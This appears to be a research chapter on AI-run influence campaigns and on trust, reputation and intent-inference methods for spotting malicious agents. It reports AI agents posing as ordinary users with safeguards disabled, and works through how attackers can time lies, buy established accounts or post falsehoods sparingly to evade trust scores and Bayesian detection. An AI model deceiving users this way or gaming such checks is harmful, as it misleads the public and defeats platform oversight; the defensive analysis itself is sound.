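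A researcher who knows both error rates can work backwards from 14% to 5%, but the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the researcher believes the software flags 8% of humans, the same 14% implies that 7.3% of accounts are bots. With a false-alarm rate of 12%, it implies 2.6%.

The error rates of bot detection software are hard to estimate. Researchers measure them on accounts already labelled as human or automated, and the software may do worse on other accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tracked the scores that Botometer, a widely used detector, gave to 4,134 accounts of known type over three months. The scores were imprecise, especially for accounts in German, and varied enough over time for accounts to cross the threshold between human and bot.

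Mistakes in bot detection can also distort estimates of what bots do. A person who posts political links all day looks more like a bot than a person who posts once a week. If frequent posters also share more low-credibility articles, a detector that mistakes them for bots will exaggerate bots' role in spreading those articles, even if it gets the total number of bots right.

Whether an account is automated doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Some bots only post earthquake warnings, and a paid worker can do harm by running 20 false identities by hand. Many operations combine automation with human work. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), real people with established accounts can select and pass on material that a language model has written, so that a centrally run campaign looks like the work of ordinary citizens.

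Language models probably make bots harder to detect. Platforms can look for regular posting times, duplicated text and shared technical traces, but as Schroeder and colleagues point out, models can vary the timing, voice and framing of their messages. Error rates measured on older bots may therefore be too low for newer ones. Detectors also tend to be weaker in languages with little training data, including many African ones. Models that write propaganda are also weaker in these languages, but attackers can hire local people or switch to a more widely used language.

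### Campaigns run by AI agents

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 18 September 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had each gone beyond using AI to write posts. They had deployed hundreds of AI agents (language models that can operate software) on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened accounts, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages with very little human involvement.

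The operators used Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and had usually switched off the safeguards against this kind of use. A company such as OpenAI can close the account of a customer who misuses its model, but a researcher at the Brookings Institution points out in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a syndicated version of the story, that nobody can do this when operators run a model on their own machines.

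The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, posted popular memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers. That figure measures their potential audience, and some of the followers may also have been bots.

Investigators traced the two Israeli campaigns to private companies. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its accounts joined discussions about the coming Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. In The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek denies that the company runs influence campaigns. He says it was doing defensive research into how people could misuse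 DeepSeek, a Chinese model with weak safeguards.

The accounts might have posted on both sides because their operator was running a test that needed activity but had no political aim, or because the operator wanted people to quarrel. Users who met these accounts did not know they were talking to software.

Sellek's figures also cast some doubt on the claim that agents ran the campaigns from start to finish. A US security official told the Times that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts. Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to the agents, and that only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to attract engagement, but he said they had little success. Sellek has an interest in making the project sound small, but the officials who described it were anonymous, and nobody has published data that would show which account is right.

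Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some support to the Times's account in an August 2026 report. It called such experiments a "technically significant development" and described AI as part of automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content with little human help. It named Iranian and Israeli campaigns but gave no details. Meta's report may not be independent confirmation, because major technology companies took part in the investigation that the Times describes.

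Other operations have used AI for more limited tasks. OpenAI shut down a Russian and an Iranian operation in October 2026 that had used ChatGPT to support fake journalists and a "think-tank" that covertly spread propaganda against Ukraine, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*. Leaked documents described in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) suggest that the Chinese company GoLaxy used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that states were also using chatbots to plan campaigns, though three weeks before the American midterm elections it wasn't clear that anyone was using those tactics to target the elections.

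### The 200,000 accounts that X removed

On 27 August, in the largest takedown of 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. As far as anyone outside X can tell, the takedown had little to do with sophisticated agents. Only 200 of the accounts had posted about opposition to AI data centres in the United States, the subject that made the news.

According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026), those 200 accounts posted that data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid, and that ordinary families were subsidising rich companies. Data support many of these concerns, and X called the debate legitimate. The accounts misled readers about who was speaking and how many speakers there were. X did not disclose who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people they reached or what the other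 199,800 accounts were doing.

A researcher at Clemson University found that most of the bots had no engagement at all, as Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*. This makes it hard to attribute the public backlash against data centres to them, although accounts without engagement could still have affected which topics X's software counted as popular.

Networks of this size date back to at least 2019. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, reports that in August of that year Twitter identified 936 accounts in a Chinese state operation against protesters in Hong Kong. It also suspended roughly 200,000 more in the network around them, most of which were not yet very active. A year later it disclosed 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 others that amplified them. These figures count only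 the accounts Twitter caught, so they depend on how hard it looked as well as on how many existed.

Bots can also be used to bury information rather than to persuade. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, accused the Chinese government of flooding search results with pornography during political unrest so that its citizens couldn't find out what was happening. He estimated that 5 to 10 million accounts were available for this. He gave this figure in an online exchange, not as a published measurement, but Chinese-language users had complained about the same kind of spam during the protests against pandemic lockdowns in November 2022.

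Outsiders are also less able to check such claims than they used to be. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, social media researcher Renée DiResta (2026) uses the X takedown to show what the United States lost when it dismantled much of its capacity to study foreign influence campaigns, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

### Have AI swarms arrived?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder and different co-authors warned of an attacker much more capable than traditional bots, which repeat slogans. A swarm would consist of AI agents with memories and lasting identities that could join online communities, hold conversations, answer critics and keep a story consistent across thousands of accounts. The main danger they see is false consensus, where a view appears to have wide support because one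 system is posting it from many accounts.

The October paper by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues turns this warning into a definition that researchers can test. A swarm has several agents that coordinate, keep their identities or roles over time, adapt to what happens around them and divide up the work among themselves. A large volume of AI-written posts doesn't qualify, and neither does a set of accounts that repost central messages on a schedule. The paper arranges AI-assisted campaigns in four levels:

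1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. Many false personas post coordinated content, but people still direct most of what they do.
3. Agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, and coordinate across accounts with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and keep it going by themselves.

Schroeder and colleagues write that there is "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations on a large scale. They call the fourth level speculative and expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, because a campaign still needs local knowledge, credible accounts and political judgement.

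Much of the apparent conflict between this and what the Times had reported a few weeks earlier disappears when the reported campaigns are classified by level. Agents that open accounts and coordinate messages with minimal supervision have gone beyond the second level. They would reach the third if they also adjusted to engagement. Meta described systems that "adapt" content, which may mean that they do this but does not establish it. Nobody has reported agents that set their own goals. Sellek counted about 1,000 working accounts controlled by IntelEye's agents, and the officials themselves called the campaigns crude.

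The two accounts are harder to reconcile on autonomous swarms. The October paper describes them as still primarily experimental, but if the Times is right, states and companies have already tried something close to a swarm on the public. The evidence for this is largely anonymous statements, so "no clear evidence" is a fair summary for now, but it is not a reason to think the technique is years away.

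### Whether campaigns change minds

The evidence that influence campaigns change opinions is weaker than the evidence that they exist. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) grants that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign propaganda, but leaves open whether that propaganda influences public opinion.

In the best-known attempt to measure an effect on users, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency that had appeared in their feeds during the 2016 election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and those who saw the most were mainly people who already identified strongly as Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. A sample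 of this size could miss a small effect, which might matter in a close election, but the result rules out large effects among the people surveyed.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) report in *Cheap Tricks* that AI has made influence campaigns faster and larger, whereas researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated and deceptive. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that began to use AI. The site then published more articles, and a survey experiment did not detect any loss of credibility. Publishing more, equally believable articles could increase a site's influence if people read them.

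Other researchers think belief is the wrong thing to measure. In Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University describe their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invented stories of corruption by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In one, his wife spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, and the story is hard to discuss without naming Cartier. The researchers could therefore track its spread by counting how many posts on X about Zelenskyy also mentioned Cartier, before and after the story came out.

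The analysis covered 11 of the campaign's false stories over a year and a half. In the week after its release, a story accounted for an average of about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy. Talk of the stories rose sharply from almost nothing, so the campaign very likely caused it. The figure doesn't show what people thought, because it also counts people who used a story's keyword to mock or debunk it. The 11 stories were well documented, so they may have drawn more attention than the campaign's other false stories.

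Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because politicians may mistake what they see online for public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues describe a similar risk in Africa, where the International Telecommunication Union estimates that 36% of people used the internet in 2025. Many journalists, officials and politicians are online, so a campaign could reach radio listeners through them, while a correction posted online might never reach those listeners. Nobody has yet measured how often politicians or journalists are misled in this way. Their mistake would resemble that of voters in the gerrymandering game, who take their own part of a network for the whole.

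### How real attackers differ from those in the models

Real campaigns support the assumption that identities are cheap, with some qualifications. Sellek's figures imply that nine out of ten purchased accounts didn't work. If the company couldn't use those at all, each working account cost it ten times the purchase price. A platform can therefore make a Sybil attack (one operator posing as many users) considerably more expensive without catching every fake account. But the added expense would hardly matter to an owner who already had the millions of old accounts that Bier described.

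The models are less reliable on how much it helps to use many agents. In the simulations by Aymanns and colleagues, disinformation worked best when it was spread over several agents, but every agent there has neighbours who see what it does. Most of the Chinese bots on X had no such neighbours. Storm-1516 instead used influencers who already had an audience inclined to believe the stories. This fits better with the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, where a few forceful agents need direct reach to mislead a large, well-connected society.

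Bots in the models usually post falsehoods and never change their behaviour. In the game by Jones and colleagues, fact-checkers reduce the payoff of anyone who shares false news. That penalty would not affect an account that amplifies a true complaint about electricity prices. The agents in the September reports also tried to pass for ordinary users. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told the Times that agents can blend in and look more human than earlier bots. A defence that checks only whether posts are true, or only whether accounts seem automated, will miss some of these campaigns.

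Bot owners' motives are more mixed than those in the models. An influencer who spreads a Russian story for money is selfish, like the paid troll described earlier. IntelEye says it was testing defences. A government that amplifies one side of a dispute may only want that side to win, and would be just as happy to use true stories. Flooding search results comes closest to malice as defined earlier. Its purpose is to make a shared source of information useless to the people who rely on it, which can succeed completely even if nobody believes a false claim.

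## Estimating which agents can be trusted

When bots pass for ordinary users and nobody can check every claim, people and programs have to decide whose reports to rely on. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) describes this as assessing how reliable others are before depending on them. Trust in this sense is an estimate of reliability, which a trust score expresses as a number, usually between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation is an estimate based on others' experiences with it.

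Trust differs from cooperation. A shopkeeper who weighs every delivery may cooperate with a supplier for years without trusting it. Trusting an agent also differs from knowing its motives. An honest witness and one that is waiting until election day to lie have the same record until that day, and working out their objectives is a separate problem.

### Trust as less checking

Many game-theoretic studies measure trust by how much people cooperate, so they can't test whether trust causes cooperation. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han et al., 2025) instead measures how often an agent checks on its partner. Checking uses resources, such as the time it takes to find out whether goods bought online are genuine.

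In one model, two agents play a social dilemma for 50 rounds on average, and an agent must pay to learn whether its partner cooperated. A tit-for-tat agent copies its partner's last move, so it pays in every round. A trust-based cooperator starts by playing tit-for-tat. Once it has seen enough cooperation, it cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently.

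Suppose mutual cooperation yields a payoff of 1 per round, each check reduces the payoff by 0.25, trust takes three rounds to establish and p is 0.25. Over 50 rounds, checks reduce tit-for-tat's total payoff by 12.5 and the trust-based cooperator's by about 3.7.

The model also includes an exploiter that cooperates until its partner trusts it and then always defects. It defects for 1/p rounds on average before its partner catches it, which is four rounds here. If it earns 1.5 in each of those rounds, it ends the game with about 8, while two trust-based cooperators paired with each other end with about 46.

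Perret and colleagues modelled a population of 100 agents that tended to copy the strategies of agents that earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when checking on others had an intermediate cost, and adding trust-based strategies raised cooperation at every cost studied. In Stag Hunt, trust-based cooperators were also common but hardly raised cooperation, because agents that always cooperate do well there without checking.

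Trust is more useful when agents occasionally make mistakes. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations, whereas a trusting agent misses most accidents because it checks only occasionally. With mistakes, trust raised cooperation in Stag Hunt too. Lowering the probability of checking, p, from 0.25 to 0.04 raised cooperation in Stag Hunt and Chicken but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, where an exploiter could then expect to get away with about 21 rounds of defection instead of four.

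The exploiter follows a fixed script and becomes rarer when it earns less than others. A malicious agent, however, might accept the low payoff and harm every new partner for four rounds.

### Counting true and false reports

A common way to calculate a trust score comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who had online commerce in mind. It starts from a uniform prior, which means that before any evidence arrives, every level of reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s true reports and f false ones, the estimate is

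trust score = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

A new agent therefore starts at 0.5, and one with eight true reports and two false ones has a score of 9/12, or 0.75. The method takes its name from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of reliability is, given the evidence. An agent with one true and one false report has the same score as an agent with 100 of each, but the curve's standard deviation is 0.22 for the first and 0.035 for the second, so the second estimate is much more certain.

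The formula assumes that each agent tells the truth with a fixed probability, and an attacker can exploit this by changing its behaviour. An agent with 50 true reports has a score of 51/52, or 0.98. If it then tells five lies in a row, its score is still 51/57, or 0.89, well above that of the agent with eight true reports out of ten.

The usual remedy is to give older evidence less weight, for example by multiplying both counts by 0.9 before adding each new report. The 50 true reports then count as about ten, which gives a score of 0.92, and the five lies lower it to 0.57.

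Forgetting makes the scores of honest agents that make mistakes lower and less stable. If an agent is right 90% of the time, plain counting eventually gives it a score close to 0.9. With fading, its score averages only 0.83, because the evidence never amounts to more than ten reports and the prior keeps pulling the score towards 0.5. Two errors in a row, which such an agent makes about once in 110 reports, lower it from 0.83 to 0.69.

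Fading also helps liars regain trust. After another 29 true reports, the five lies have lost 95% of their weight and the attacker's score is back above 0.9.

### Relying on witnesses

An agent with little experience of a stranger can ask others about it, but they may lie. Malicious witnesses can praise one another or accuse honest agents. TRAVOS, a trust model from 2006, therefore combines an agent's own experience with witness reports and gives less weight to witnesses that have proved unreliable. Babashov and Gini (2026), in *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, use a simple version of this idea:

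witness estimate = sum of (credibility × report) / sum of credibilities

trust = (1 − β) × own estimate + β × witness estimate

The weight β is larger when the agent has little evidence of its own.

Suppose a stranger has given an agent two true reports, so the agent's own estimate is 0.75. Two witnesses, each with a credibility of 0.9, rate the stranger at 0.2, while an accomplice of the stranger with a credibility of 0.2 rates it at 0.95. The plain average of the three ratings is 0.45, but weighting by credibility reduces it to 0.28. If β is 0.5, the agent's trust in the stranger is 0.51.

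This formula has two weaknesses. First, if the accomplice is the only witness, its credibility appears in both sums and cancels out, so its rating of 0.95 counts in full. A safer rule would move ratings from witnesses with low credibility towards 0.5. Second, the credibilities of accomplices add up. Having ten accomplices instead of one raises the witness estimate from 0.28 to 0.59, so a system that discounts witnesses still needs to make identities hard to create.

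Estimating a witness's credibility also requires separate evidence, such as how often its past ratings agreed with what happened later. Some systems save effort by using the witness's ordinary trust score instead, but a seller that always delivers on time may still lie about its rivals.

A system can rule out false accusations by recording only good conduct. False praise still works, though, and nobody can tell an agent with a long history of misconduct from a newcomer. The backup service described earlier instead accepts an accusation only if there are more accusers than there could be liars.

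### Passing opinions through a network

In a large network, an agent may not know anyone who has dealt directly with a given stranger. *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Gil and colleagues, 2022) studies how opinions about whom to trust can spread through several intermediaries. The networks it studies have one-way links, so an agent may send messages to agents it can't observe.

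Each message comes with a noisy hint about its sender, a number between 0 and 1. Robots, for example, can get such hints from the physical properties of a wireless signal. The hints average more than 0.5 for honest senders and less than 0.5 for malicious ones. Each agent then forms its opinions as follows:

1. For a sender that it observes directly, it adds up the differences between the hints and 0.5, and trusts the sender unless the total is negative.
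2. For any other agent, it averages the opinions of the senders it trusts, and trusts that agent if the average is at least 0.5.

In the simulations, hints about honest senders were spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.75, and hints about malicious ones between 0.25 and 0.65. A single hint therefore points the wrong way 37.5% of the time, but after 30 hints the total has the wrong sign only about 1% of the time. Once an agent has identified its malicious senders, it ignores their praise and accusations.

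Akgün and colleagues prove that every honest agent eventually judges every other agent correctly, with probability 1, if the network meets two conditions. Information must be able to travel from any honest agent to any other through honest agents alone, and at least one honest agent must observe each malicious one. The proof sets no limit on the proportion of malicious agents. The backup service's limit of about a third doesn't apply here because the agents receive hints that malicious agents can't manipulate. In 500 trials with 40 honest agents and 60 malicious ones, the honest agents always succeeded, after 58 rounds on average in randomly connected networks and 113 when the honest agents formed a ring.

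A small example shows why the second condition matters. Two honest agents observe one malicious agent, but neither observes its accomplice. Until they identify the malicious agent, its praise of the accomplice influences their opinion. They then ignore the malicious agent, but each can only average its own opinion of the accomplice with the other's, so no new evidence corrects the mistake. The honest agents misjudged the accomplice in all ten trials.

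The liars in these simulations knew who was honest and followed a fixed rule of always reporting the opposite. The proof also covers liars that adapt their reports, but not attackers that can change the hints. This is a serious limitation for social media, where account owners largely control the available hints, such as an account's age or posting pattern.

### Trust as a filter on messages

A trust estimate is useful only if it changes what an agent does. A learning agent can use it to filter messages, feed it to its policy as an additional input, or use it to switch between ways of behaving.

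In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) trained agents to filter messages. Sixteen agents on a square grid each hold a value of 0 or 1, and 1 is correct. In each of 30 steps, every agent sends its value to its neighbours, then picks at random from its own value and those it has received. Unreliable agents always send 0. If no agent filters messages, a single unreliable agent will eventually bring all the others to 0, because it never changes its value and they do.

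Each reliable agent keeps a list of the neighbours it trusts and ignores the rest. It uses Q-learning to learn when to add or remove a neighbour. Its reward is 1 if it and its neighbours all hold the correct value (presumably only the reliable neighbours count, since the others never hold it) and −1 otherwise. The experiments used 30 random arrangements, with 20,000 training games for each, and varied the proportion of reliable agents from 25% to 100%.

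The filter significantly increased the share of reliable agents with the correct value, compared with trusting everyone. It also helped when unreliable agents sent 0 or 1 at random, and it performed similarly on grids of up to 100 agents. But the agents trusted far fewer neighbours than they should have and often kept their own values instead.

When an agent decides whom to trust, it sees only its current list, not the messages. It can therefore learn during training which positions on the grid to ignore, but it can't respond if a neighbour starts to lie later. This design also means that the filter can stop errors from spreading but can't correct them. If 30% of the reliable agents start with the wrong value, on average no more than 70% can end up with the correct one, even if they know exactly who is unreliable. The unreliable agents followed fixed rules throughout.

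### Trust as an input and a switch

The filter needs to know who sent each message. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, proposed Emergent Trust Learning for situations where agents are anonymous. Each agent keeps a trust value between −1 and 1 and updates it from its own results:

new trust = old trust + α × support − β × dissatisfaction + γ × (long-run trust − old trust)

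Support measures how favourable the latest outcome was, dissatisfaction measures harm or unfairness, and α, β and γ are weights. The agent's policy takes trust as an input. The agent also experiments less when trust is above 0.5 and conditions look stable, mostly repeating what has worked.

The main test uses a tower with four floors and one agent on each. A platform with four units of food moves down from the top, and each agent may take up to two units. All four survive if each takes one, but an agent's reward depends only on what it eats and whether it starves. After every round, the agents move to random floors. With Emergent Trust Learning, the success rate stayed above 90%, while two standard learning methods did not reach stable cooperation. In another test, all agents had to take two units for the first 200 episodes. Success was close to zero then, but rose above 90% after about 3,000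 episodes.

All the agents in the tower were willing to change once the forced greed ended. Suppose instead that one agent always takes two units while the others each take one. In three rounds out of four, the greedy agent is on one of the upper three floors, so the agent at the bottom gets nothing. The others can't tell who is responsible, so their trust in the whole situation falls. Low trust makes agents more self-protective, and they may then take food from one another.

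Chen and colleagues also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament with 500-round games. The opponents followed fixed strategies, including one that cooperated at first and later defected to exploit trust. Emergent Trust Learning had the highest success rate, measured as the share of games with an average payoff above 2.5. This measure isn't well suited to testing defences. An agent can't earn more than 1 per round against an opponent that always defects, so it counts as a failure whether it limits its losses or is exploited for the whole game.

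### Comparing sources of trust

Babashov and Gini tested five ways of estimating trust in 25-round games against 47 strategies. Their agents add a trust-based bonus to the learned value of each action. They can also use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game, and a neural network that passes trust estimates between agents. Constant mutual cooperation would earn 75 points per game.

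| Type of trust | Evidence | Average points | Points against probing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAVOS-like | Own experience and discounted witness reports | 63.3 | 50.4 |
| Hearsay | Witness reports only | 63.3 | 50.4 |
| Personal | Own experience only | 61.4 | 33.2 |
| Bayesian | Probabilities that the opponent is a cooperator, reciprocator or defector | 53.6 | 34.8 |
| Adversarial | Deliberately falsified witness reports | 45.2 | 46.8 |

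Witness reports seem to have helped most against probing opponents, which test whether they can get away with defecting. An agent that relies on its own experience has to suffer a few defections before it learns to be careful. Across all opponents, however, the average advantage of witness reports over personal trust was far too small to be statistically significant. The only significant differences were between the adversarial type and the top three.

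The TRAVOS-like and hearsay agents had identical results against every class of opponent, which suggests that the TRAVOS-like agents' own experience had no effect in this experiment. Babashov and Gini did not test versions without trust or without tree search, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

The experiment also uses the payoffs of Chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A lone defector gets 5, mutual cooperators get 3 each, a lone cooperator gets 0 and mutual defectors get −1 each, so an agent that is certain its opponent will defect does better to cooperate. The experiment therefore shows little about how trust protects agents in a game where cooperating with a defector is the worst outcome. Some of the 47 opponents adjusted to their partner's record, but all followed rules written in advance, and none learned how to exploit a trust estimate.

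### Trust that falls faster than it rises

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) is software containing 20 test environments in which agents both cooperate and compete. In the five that concern trust, two agents repeatedly choose how much to cooperate, and their trust in each other affects their payoffs. Trust rises at a rate of 0.10 when the partner cooperates more than expected and falls at a rate of 0.30 when it cooperates less. A separate reputation value changes more slowly and preserves the effect of earlier behaviour.

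In a simplified version, suppose each good act closes 10% of the gap between current trust and 1, while each bad act removes 30% of current trust. One bad act then takes trust from 0.9 to 0.63, and it takes 13 good acts to restore it. This deters betrayal but also penalizes agents that make mistakes. An agent that behaves well 90% of the time would have an average trust of 0.75, compared with 0.9 if trust rose and fell at the same rate.

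One of the trust environments represents a joint venture between Samsung and Sony to make LCD screens, and it met 59 of 60 criteria drawn from the venture's history. Others represent a negotiation and the recovery of trust after a crisis. Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms in all 20 environments, with three kinds of reward and seven random seeds each.

These agents can adapt to each other, unlike most of the adversaries described so far, but they aren't malicious. Each agent's reward is its own payoff, its own payoff plus a share of its partner's, or the group's average. An agent can therefore be indifferent to its partner, but none has its partner's loss as a goal. Testing malice would require giving the partner's payoff a negative weight in the reward.

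### Reputation and social norms

Game theorists call it indirect reciprocity when reputation lets strangers cooperate, as described earlier. It requires a social norm, a rule that assigns each agent a good or bad reputation based on what it did and to whom.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared norms in a population of 500 Q-learners. The agents met in random pairs and played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, knowing their own reputation and their partner's. Four of the norms assign reputations as follows:

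| What the agent did | Image Score | Shunning | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good partner | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Cooperated with a bad partner | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Defected against a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Defected against a bad partner | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |

The population learned to cooperate under Simple Standing and Stern Judging but fell into mutual defection under the other norms. This may be because only these two norms let an agent refuse a bad partner without losing its own good reputation, as the last row of the table shows. Under either norm, cooperation became dominant once enough agents had learned to treat good and bad partners differently, and Stern Judging needed fewer such agents than Simple Standing.

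A central authority assigned all reputations honestly in this experiment, and none of the agents was malicious. Chiva Gil plans to study agents that spread reputations through gossip, some of it dishonest. The two successful norms would probably respond differently if an attacker got an honest agent labelled as bad. Under Stern Judging, any agent that cooperated with the victim would also get a bad reputation, even if it knew the label was false, and agents that defected against the victim would get good ones. Simple Standing would let agents cooperate with the victim and keep their good reputations. Stern Judging, which needs fewer supporters to get started, may therefore be easier to turn against honest agents.

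Reputation also has to work when agents are unsure which game they are playing. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained ten agents with deep Q-networks to play two-player public goods games with different multipliers. With a multiplier of 1.5, which makes the game a dilemma, the agents cooperated 78% of the time if they knew the multiplier but only 16% if they received a very inaccurate reading of it. Adding reputations under a version of Stern Judging raised the lower rate to 33%.

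Cooperation rose when some of the learners were replaced with agents that always followed the norm. It reached 64% when half of the agents were norm-followers and 98% when nine tenths were, though part of the increase may be the norm-followers' own cooperation. When nine tenths were norm-followers, agents also cooperated 45% of the time at a multiplier of 0.5, where every contribution makes the group poorer. This experiment had no malicious agents either, and only one reputation in a thousand was assigned wrongly.

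### An attacker that knows the scoring rule

An attacker can study the scoring rule and adapt to it. Suppose a platform relies on an account as long as its score under the beta formula is at least 0.8. With plain counting, an account with 50 true reports can tell 11 lies in a row before its score falls below that level. If it spreads out its lies, it can lie in about one report in five indefinitely.

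If old evidence fades by a factor of 0.9 per report, the attacker can lie only once in every 12 reports. The same rule also excludes honest agents. If an honest agent is wrong 10% of the time, 57% of its errors come within eight reports of the previous one, and each of these drops its trust score below 0.8.

The attacker in this example is wrong in about 8% of its reports, a lower error rate than the honest agent's. It does more harm because it chooses when to be wrong, and can tell the truth 11 times about the weather and then lie about where to vote. Giving more weight to reports on important subjects when estimating trust would help, if the platform can identify those subjects in advance. The platform could also check whom an account's errors tend to hurt, since honest mistakes should not consistently favour one side.

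An attacker that doesn't want to wait to build a good record can buy an established account that already has one. The account's score is then based on the previous owner's behavior. Fading limits the damage because the old record soon counts for less, but the buyer may only want to tell one well-timed lie.

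## Inferring what another agent wants

A trust score doesn't explain why some of an agent's reports are false. A correction may stop someone who believes a false story, and cutting off payments may stop someone who posts it for money. Neither works on an account whose purpose is to mislead, so the platform has to exclude it or limit its reach. Choosing the right response therefore requires intention inference, which means working out an agent's objective from its behaviour.

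### Bayes' rule and hidden types

Since John Harsanyi's work of 1967, game theorists have represented a hidden objective as a type. An agent knows its own type, while others can only assign probabilities to it. They start with a prior probability and revise it by Bayes' rule as they watch the agent act:

new odds of malice = old odds × (chance of the act if malicious) / (chance of the act if not)

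Suppose that 5% of accounts are malicious bots, so the odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 19. A bot's posts are each false with probability 0.6, and other accounts' posts with probability 0.1. A false post multiplies the odds of malice by 6, and a true post by 4/9. One false post raises the probability of malice from 0.05 to 0.24, two in a row to 0.65, and three to 0.92.

Counting accounts gives the same answer. Among 100,000 accounts, 5,000 are bots, and 1,080 of these bots will begin with three false posts. Another 95 of the 95,000 other accounts will do the same. Of the 1,175 accounts that begin this way, 92% are bots.

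If the bots limit their probability of posting something false to 0.2, only 40 of them will begin with three false posts, compared with the same 95 others. Three false posts in a row then raise the probability of malice to only 0.30.

### What it costs to stay hidden

A bot that posts falsehoods less often does less harm per post but survives longer. Suppose the platform knows how often bots post falsehoods and excludes an account once the probability that it is malicious reaches 90%. A bot whose posts are false 60% of the time is typically excluded after about seven posts, four of them false. At 20%, it lasts for about 116 posts, 23 of them false. An ordinary account would post about 12 falsehoods in 116 posts, so the 20% bot adds about 12 more than an ordinary account would, while the 60% bot adds between three and four.

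The careful bot does more than three times as much extra harm before the platform excludes it, but it needs about 17 times as many posts to do so. If only ten posts remained before an election, the careful bot would publish two falsehoods and the blunt bot would publish four. An attacker therefore does better to be blunt if it has a deadline or can replace an excluded account cheaply.

The careful bot does even better if the platform expects every bot to be blunt. Typically, one in five of its posts is false, so five posts multiply the odds of malice by 6 × (4/9)⁴, or 0.23. After ten posts in this proportion, the estimated probability of malice falls from 5% to 0.3%. Any bot with a rate of false posts below about 31% will look more innocent the longer the platform watches it. The platform can avoid this by including careful bots as a separate type, but it will still need a long record to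 recognise them.

### Working backwards from choices to rewards

Bayes' rule needs a list of types and a description of how each one behaves. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with less information. It looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a high reward under a given reward function.

In the four-player public goods game, for example, suppose a player's true reward is its own payoff plus w times the total payoff of the other three. A selfish player has w = 0, a generous one has a positive w, and a malicious one has a negative w. Each choice the player makes narrows the range of possible values of w.

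| Observed choice | Effect on own payoff | Effect on the others' total | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds when the multiplier is 1.6 | +0.6 | −1.2 | w is below 0.5 |
| Withholds when the multiplier is 4.8 | −0.2 | −3.6 | w is below −0.06 |
| Pays 0.1 to destroy 0.3 of each other player's payoff | −0.1 | −0.9 | w is below −0.11 |
| Pays 0.4 to do the same | −0.4 | −0.9 | w is below −0.44 |

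Withholding in the ordinary game is weak evidence of malice, because selfish and even mildly generous players also withhold. A player who gives up 0.1 but refuses to give up 0.4 must have a w between −0.44 and −0.11.

That range still allows for different motives. A spiteful player who wants to maximise its lead over the average of the other three has a w of −1/3. So does a malicious player who doesn't compare itself with anyone but weights others' losses a third as much as its own payoff, so no choice in this game can distinguish the two. With only one opponent, the spiteful player's w would change to −1 and the malicious player's would stay at −1/3, so they could behave differently.

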